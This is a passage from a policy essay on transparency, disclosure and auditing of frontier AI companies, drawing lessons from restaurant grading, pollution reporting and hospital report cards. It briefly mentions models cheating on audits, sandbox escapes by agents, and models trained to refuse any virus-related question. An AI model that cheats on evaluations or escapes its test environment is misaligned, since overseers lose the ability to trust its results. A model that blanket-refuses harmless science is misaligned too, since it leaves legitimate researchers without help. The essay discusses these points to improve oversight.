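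Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable. METR explained its methods in its report on the Hugging Face attack, for example, but did not publish the prompts it gave its AI agents or the code it used. She still thinks a careful reader of that report could judge what happened about as well as she could, but this is not true of the Anthropic assessment.

### Ways to release more

**Delayed release** would suit information that loses its commercial value with time. Anthropic could commit now to publishing METR's full report in, say, six months, after removing anything still dangerous. The evidence would come too late to affect an urgent decision, because at METR's estimated pace, AI would progress more in those six months than it previously did in eleven. But scientists could still check whether METR's judgement had been sound, and an evaluator who expects this has another reason to be careful.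 The company would need to set the date in advance, since it can always find a reason to wait longer.

Companies can publish **ranges** to inform readers without revealing sensitive details. In August, the company could have said that AI had sped up research by "somewhere between 1.6 and 2.3 times" (an invented range). Readers would have learned that the speedup might have exceeded a factor of two, but nothing about the company's methods. Similarly, a company could publish a growth rate, such as a tripling of its spending on AI agents, without giving the amount. A company can choose a range too wide to be useful, so an evaluator who knows the true figure should confirm that the range is reasonable.

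Secure reading rooms would let selected scientists study the full evidence without taking copies away. The US Census Bureau already does something similar with confidential records, and its staff check researchers' results before releasing them. But an AI training method may be short enough to remember, so a reading room would be safer for long tables of test results than for descriptions of algorithms. It would also need rules about whether visitors could later work for a competitor, and somebody other than the company should choose the visitors.

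**A second evaluator with the same access** would be the most useful addition for a case like Anthropic's. METR's assessment took its team about six person-months, so a company of Anthropic's size could easily afford another. The second team should write down its conclusions before it sees METR's. If METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the acceleration and the other team said 30%, the public would learn that the evidence was ambiguous without Anthropic having to reveal any training methods.

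If METR and a second team both learned the facts from the same people at Anthropic, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looked. METR believed that the two employees it worked with most closely knew more than anyone else about measuring the company's speed-up. A second team should interview other people and request its own data. Few organisations are qualified to do this work, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

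Congress could get the evidence without Anthropic's agreement. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants legislators to see METR's full report. A committee could read the report in private, which would end Anthropic's control over who sees it without giving it to every competitor. But most members of Congress would need technical help to judge evidence that divided METR's researchers.

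### The AI 2040 plan

The AI 2040 transparency plan, from the project Kokotajlo presents, would go much further. It assumes that the United States and China have agreed to limit AI development and need to check that the other is keeping its word. The plan compares three ways to run AI research under such a deal, with rough guesses about how many of the new algorithms would leak to secret projects:

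| Option | Who could see the research | Share of algorithmic advances expected to leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and American and Chinese auditors on site; the public might get partly redacted reports | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who couldn't leave the site or send information out | About 14% |

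A fourth option would ban large-scale AI research altogether, so there would be little left to disclose.

The plan favours total transparency. The public could see the code, the experiments and the AI systems' written reasoning, but not the weights, some of the training data or certain technical settings. Anyone could request information from the research data centres. The centres could send out only about one megabyte a second in total, which would make it hard to smuggle out a model. At that speed, a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days to send, even if nobody else used the connection. A public database would keep a copy of everything sent.

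Filtered transparency is closest to what METR has at Anthropic, but on the plan's numbers it looks like a poor tradeoff compared with total transparency. It would cut leaks by less than a third, mainly because researchers would still carry ideas out in their heads, and it would deprive most scientists of the evidence. However, the leak figures are guesses by people who say they aren't security experts, and different guesses could reverse the comparison.

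Their argument for openness also depends on the international deal. If every company had to share its methods, none could gain much of a lead by discovering a new one, so they would have less reason to race. The deal would also restrict the development of new algorithms, so there would be fewer secrets to leak. No such deal protects Anthropic today, so if it alone published its methods, its competitors could use them without sharing their own.

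A smaller agreement could reduce that problem for some kinds of information. If the leading developers all published test scores for their internal models on the same day every three months, none would have to reveal its position while its competitors hid theirs. A company outside the agreement would still benefit from the results, but it would learn only how far ahead the others were, not how they got there.

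## Does closer oversight change behaviour, and what does it cost?

Published evidence makes AI safer only if somebody acts on it. In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) studied eight American disclosure systems and called the way they are meant to work an "action cycle": a company publishes information, people who can act on it understand it, those people change what they do, and the company improves its conduct in response. If each of the four steps independently succeeded 70% of the time, the whole cycle would succeed only 24% of the time.

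A hygiene grade in a restaurant window gets through the cycle much more easily than an AI company's risk report:

| Step | Restaurant hygiene grade | AI company's risk report |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | A government inspector decides the grade | The company writes the report and can leave out evidence |
| Understanding | Diners see an A, B or C | Readers face a long technical argument, with no agreed measure of risk |
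| Action | Diners can walk to the next restaurant | Customers bear little of the risk themselves and may have no safer equivalent to buy |
| Response | The owner loses sales and cleans the kitchen | The company may lose few sales, or may improve the report and not the safeguards |

Medical errors are a closer comparison. In 1999, the US Institute of Medicine estimated that hospital errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. Several states made hospitals disclose their errors, but Fung and colleagues judged these laws ineffective. The laws faced three problems that AI also has in some form: experts struggled to tell an error from an unavoidable bad outcome, most patients ignored the report cards or had little choice of hospital, and often only a few people had been present when something went wrong.

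*Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) advises governments to look for other tools when nobody agrees on how to measure a risk or when officials can't supervise the disclosures. This is a reason not to rely on publication alone to prevent an AI catastrophe, but it is a weaker objection to reports made to a regulator with technical staff who can ask questions and order changes.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

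In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, Los Angeles County voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grades, and the rule took effect in January 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) tracked inspection scores and revenue at 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Cities within the county adopted the rule at different times, which helped separate its effects from those of other changes.

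Jin and Leslie found that restaurant hygiene grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's score had made no difference to its revenue before the grades were introduced, but afterwards restaurants with an A took in about 5% more revenue than those with a B. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials and commentators cited the 20% figure in 61% of the debates it identified over adopting restaurant grades. Hospital records back to 1983 showed that a very large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before grading began. Admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same "effect".

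In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) said that the decline held up when compared with central and northern California but was not significant when compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. The end of the outbreak would also explain this pattern.

Ho and colleagues did not dispute the findings on scores and revenue. But Jin and Leslie had used the fall in illness to rule out that inspectors had simply become more generous. Without the illness finding, the higher scores are weaker evidence that kitchens got cleaner. An AI company's safety scores could likewise improve without its systems becoming safer, especially if the company designs the tests.

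### Toxic chemicals and carbon dioxide

In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Congress responded by requiring American manufacturers to report how much of certain toxic chemicals each factory released. The resulting database, the Toxics Release Inventory, began with 1987 data. Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and the Environmental Protection Agency called the programme one of the country's most cost-effective protections.

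Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, doubts that disclosure caused most of the fall in toxic releases. Nobody tracked these releases before 1987, so there was no earlier trend to compare. Bui linked oil refineries' reports to confidential census data and found that toxic releases fell as refineries spent more on controlling other air pollutants, which ordinary regulations already limited. Disclosure may have helped, most probably because state and local governments used the data to write stricter rules.

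Investors are another possible audience. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most on the day the emissions data came out later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Bui objects that such studies treated each company's share price as independent evidence, although the data for all companies came out on the same day. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant effect of the release on oil companies' share prices.

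The figures were also unreliable. Companies could estimate their releases and change the method without notice, according to the Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Toxic Releases to Reduce Pollution*. The inventory counted pounds of chemicals, so residents learned little from it about how poisonous they were. The public did not get the 2004 data until April 2006.

A later programme allowed a better test, because since 2010 only facilities that emit more than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year have had to report their emissions publicly. NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021) describes how Lavender Yang, Nicholas Muller and Pierre Jinghong Liang compared power plants above and below that threshold. Muller writes in an article for the Niskanen Center that plants that had to report cut their emissions per unit of electricity by 7% relative to the others,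 and those owned by companies in the S&P 500 share index cut them by 14%.

Tomar (2019), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found a similar fall of 7.9% in emissions from industrial facilities. Measuring emissions did not seem to reduce them unless the figures were published. Companies used the published figures to compare themselves with competitors, and appear to have been motivated by worry about future laws. This supports Cotra's hope that AI developers would learn from one another's safety evidence, though emissions are much easier to compare than safety arguments.

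### Hospitals that avoided the sickest patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery at each hospital, and later for each surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient can see risks that the data don't record. Surgeons could therefore improve their published rates by declining patients who were sicker than their records showed.

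Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested for this in *Is More Information Better?*, using records of about 1.77 million elderly heart attack patients across the country from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere. They studied all heart attack patients, rather than only those who had surgery, because surgeons choose whom to operate on but have little influence over who has a heart attack.

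After the report cards were introduced, the share of heart attack patients who had bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%. The whole increase was among healthier patients. Sicker patients became about 2.3 percentage points more likely to return to hospital with heart failure, from a base of 9.4%. The report cards also helped to steer severely ill patients towards teaching hospitals, but Dranove and colleagues concluded that the cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

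Looking only at patients who received surgery would have led to the opposite conclusion, because death rates in that group fell. Earlier studies had credited the report cards with that decline.

AI companies also know more about their work than the people who grade it, and could take similar shortcuts. A company judged on its test results could leave out a difficult test or give the model too few attempts to show what it can do. It could also train the model to refuse any question that mentions a virus, which would improve the model's score on biological misuse but leave legitimate scientists without help. A reviewer needs to know which tests the company considered and dropped, and how often its models refuse harmless requests.

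Restaurant grading is the least like AI, because diners choose often, understand the grade and have alternatives nearby. Toxic release reporting is more similar, since companies report on themselves and much of the harm falls on people who aren't their customers. Governments seem to have made the best use of that information. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* likewise finds that environmental disclosure rules often fail to change behaviour, and that those backed by legal consequences show the most promise.

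### Two tests of outside pressure on AI companies

OpenAI's change to its exit agreements is the clearest case of an AI company changing course after outside scrutiny. Within days of Vox's report in May 2024, Altman apologised for terms that could strip departing employees of their shares, and the company soon dropped them. Publicity probably caused much of the change, which came quickly and closely matched the criticism. But Altman said staff had already been revising the paperwork for about a month, so the report may only have made the change faster and more complete. The change was also easy for OpenAI to make and did not delay any product.

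Anthropic's promise to pause was much harder to keep. In the first version of its safety framework, the 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company said it would stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped that commitment in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

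Anthropic dropped the promise even though it had been public for more than two years. Outsiders had expected this. Ajeya Cotra told Transformer in May 2025 that companies would probably break their safety policies, "at least in spirit", if AI reached high levels of risk within a few years. Anthropic's new version also made regular risk reports central to the policy, so the company committed to telling the public more even as it weakened its commitment about when it would stop.

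A reasonable defence of Anthropic's change is that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But this was equally true when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, and the promise mattered most when keeping it would hurt the company. Only a rule that also bound competitors would remove this reason for breaking it.

Neither case shows what would have happened without scrutiny. Anthropic might have dropped its promise earlier if nobody had been watching, or companies might make bolder promises if critics punished them less for changing their minds. Researchers could compare thousands of restaurants, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers, and the same laws and news stories affect most of them at once. Researchers could also repeat the salmonella mistake, because if every developer improves its safeguards after a new law, the cause might be the law, a frightening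 accident or better technology.

### What compliance would cost

Paperwork takes skilled people away from other work, including safety research. Much of the cost is also fixed, so it takes a larger share of revenue at new companies. If complying with a law took ten specialists and cost $4 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.8% of it, while a start-up with $10 million would spend 40%. Such a law could therefore protect the biggest developers from competition, even if it was meant to restrain them.

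There seems to be no reliable public estimate of what SB 53, the RAISE Act or the FRONTIER Act would cost a frontier developer. The best-known European figures, published by the European Commission in 2021, are for "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission estimated that meeting its proposed rules would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or about 5% to 9% of the system's price in total. These figures are a poor guide to the cost of auditing a company that builds general-purpose models.

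METR spent six person-months investigating Anthropic's research pace, which gives a rough idea of what one investigation costs. If each evaluator cost $500,000 a year, a generous assumption, METR's work would have cost $250,000. Anthropic also had to find records, answer questions and review the drafts, which may have cost more than METR's work. Governments also have to pay for oversight. New York City, for example, budgeted $3.2 million to introduce restaurant grades, which raised its food safety budget by roughly 19%.

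The revenue thresholds in the laws remove most of the burden on small firms. Under SB 53, a company with $10 million in revenue that had trained a frontier model would not need to publish a safety framework, but it would still have to report on releases and critical incidents. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would check only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, or about $1.7 billion a year. Even a cost of $10 million a year would be about 0.6% of that.

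But a threshold also gives companies a place to move the activity they don't want to report. In the study of power plants, companies that owned plants on both sides of the reporting line raised emission rates at their exempt plants by 25% to 60%. (This may also make the 7% improvement look bigger than it was, because exempt plants were the comparison group.)

An AI company couldn't escape SB 53's revenue threshold by moving a model to a small subsidiary, because the law counts affiliates' revenue together. But it could put more effort into models trained with slightly less computing power than the law's threshold. The thresholds also leave out small companies that adapt someone else's powerful model for a dangerous purpose. Muller recommends making reporting rules as broad as possible to prevent such shifts. For AI, requiring a short incident report from every developer would do this cheaply,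 and expensive audits could be kept for the largest developers.

### Auditors, standards and capture

The supply of qualified auditors limits how closely even rich companies can be audited. Placing six evaluators at each of five companies would take 30 people, which the field could probably supply. Matching the 65 examiners that one American regulator had at JPMorgan at each of the five companies would take 325. Many of the best candidates already work for AI developers, and stricter rules on conflicts of interest would disqualify more of them. A law that required full audits immediately could lead to audits by consultants who know how to complete a checklist but not how to catch a model cheating.

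Guaranteed audit work would attract and train more people, as it did in accounting. Until then, a regulator could start with narrow checks that require more common skills, such as checking whether a company reported all its incidents. The shortage of auditors is therefore more a reason to phase in the audits, as Illinois is doing, than to abandon them.

Standards could also be fixed too early. Karnofsky accepts that premature rules, or even pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be badly designed and hold back progress. American nuclear regulators can ask for numerical risk estimates because they focus on a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor's core. AI could cause many kinds of harm that have never happened, so developers have no accident statistics to use. A law written around today's tests could make companies keep running them long after they stop being informative.

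The frequent revision he recommends would help, since Weil and colleagues find that disclosure systems decay unless they are updated as science and markets change. But revision can weaken a rule. After the Clinton administration added chemicals and industries to the Toxics Release Inventory in the 1990s, the Bush administration proposed in 2006 to excuse nearly 4,000 companies from detailed reporting.

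Large companies have the most influence over such revisions. Manufacturers had already persuaded Congress to limit which chemicals and factories the inventory covered. OpenAI supports compulsory federal audits and wants leading developers to work together on industry standards, according to CBS News. A company may support regulation because it is worried about the danger, because it can afford to comply more easily than its competitors, or both.

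Leaving the companies unregulated would not reduce their influence, since they would write all their own rules. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, which wants to slow AI development, told CBS News that governments have to lead because companies probably won't take strong enough measures themselves. Publishing the evidence behind audits, as Cotra proposes, would make a lenient auditor easier to spot.

False reassurance is harder to deal with because honest work can produce it. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places and found problems with how grading was designed and carried out. In New York, inspectors' judgements varied so much that grades were an unreliable guide to hygiene. An official "pass" for an AI company could be just as unreliable, so auditors should not give an overall grade until there is good evidence that grades predict safety.

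### The race with China

Many American opponents of regulation fear that it would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. If AI determines which country leads in military and economic power, even a short delay could matter. A lost lead would be hard to regain through legislation, and a less democratic government might set the rules for everyone else.

How much oversight would delay a release depends on the kind of oversight. A company can write a system card while it finishes the product. An outside test lasting 20 business days would delay release by about four weeks if the company had to wait for it. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 17% in four weeks. But the company could keep developing its next model during the test, so the delay would mainly affect customers.

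Government orders to stop development would slow companies more. At the same pace, a company would miss about 29% growth during a 45-day suspension under the FRONTIER Act, and about 67% during a 90-day one. The bill allows these orders only for dangers that would give a company good reason to stop anyway. China has its own checks before public release, so American companies would not be the only ones facing rules. The objection is therefore strong against long, routine waits for permission but weak against disclosure.

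### Who opposes closer oversight

President Trump has made rapid AI development national policy. In September 2026, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. Axios reported that he thinks the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Even such a president would need evidence to spot a dangerous model, and Trump himself signed the White House Accord, in which six companies promised to hire outside auditors.

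Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested the same month that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay one of its models over safety and security. The example shows that a company can delay a model without being told to, but it doesn't help outsiders judge whether Meta waited long enough or whether a competitor would do the same. Zuckerberg was also arguing against a shared slowdown, not against publishing test results.

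Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train advanced AI and so gains when companies build more of it. In December 2025, he warned that separate rules in each state would bring the industry to a halt and harm national security, and said he preferred a single federal standard. But at a Paris technology conference in June 2025, he had criticised Anthropic's approach and said that safe development should happen in the open: "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe." Taken literally, this would mean more transparency than any current American law requires.

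### When disclosure becomes compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. X sued over AB 587, a law California passed in 2022 that required large social networks to publish their terms of service and report to the state on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation.

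In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court decided that the reporting requirement in California's AB 587 was probably unconstitutional because it made companies state opinions on controversial subjects and the state could have pursued its aim with a narrower law. In a settlement the next year, California agreed not to enforce the requirement.

An AI developer could make a similar argument about a law that forced it to say how likely its product is to cause a catastrophe. Experts disagree deeply about this risk, and the company may sincerely believe it is negligible. In a lawsuit filed in December 2025, xAI used the First Amendment to challenge a separate Californian law on disclosing training data.

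Courts usually give governments more freedom to require companies to disclose plain facts about a product, such as the ingredients in food. The number of times an agent escaped its test environment, or the result of a specified test, is closer to such a fact than to an opinion about hate speech. SB 53's requirement to assess catastrophic risk is more open to legal challenge, although each company can choose its own thresholds and wording. Legislators could reduce the legal risk by asking for records and measurements and leaving an outside auditor to interpret them.
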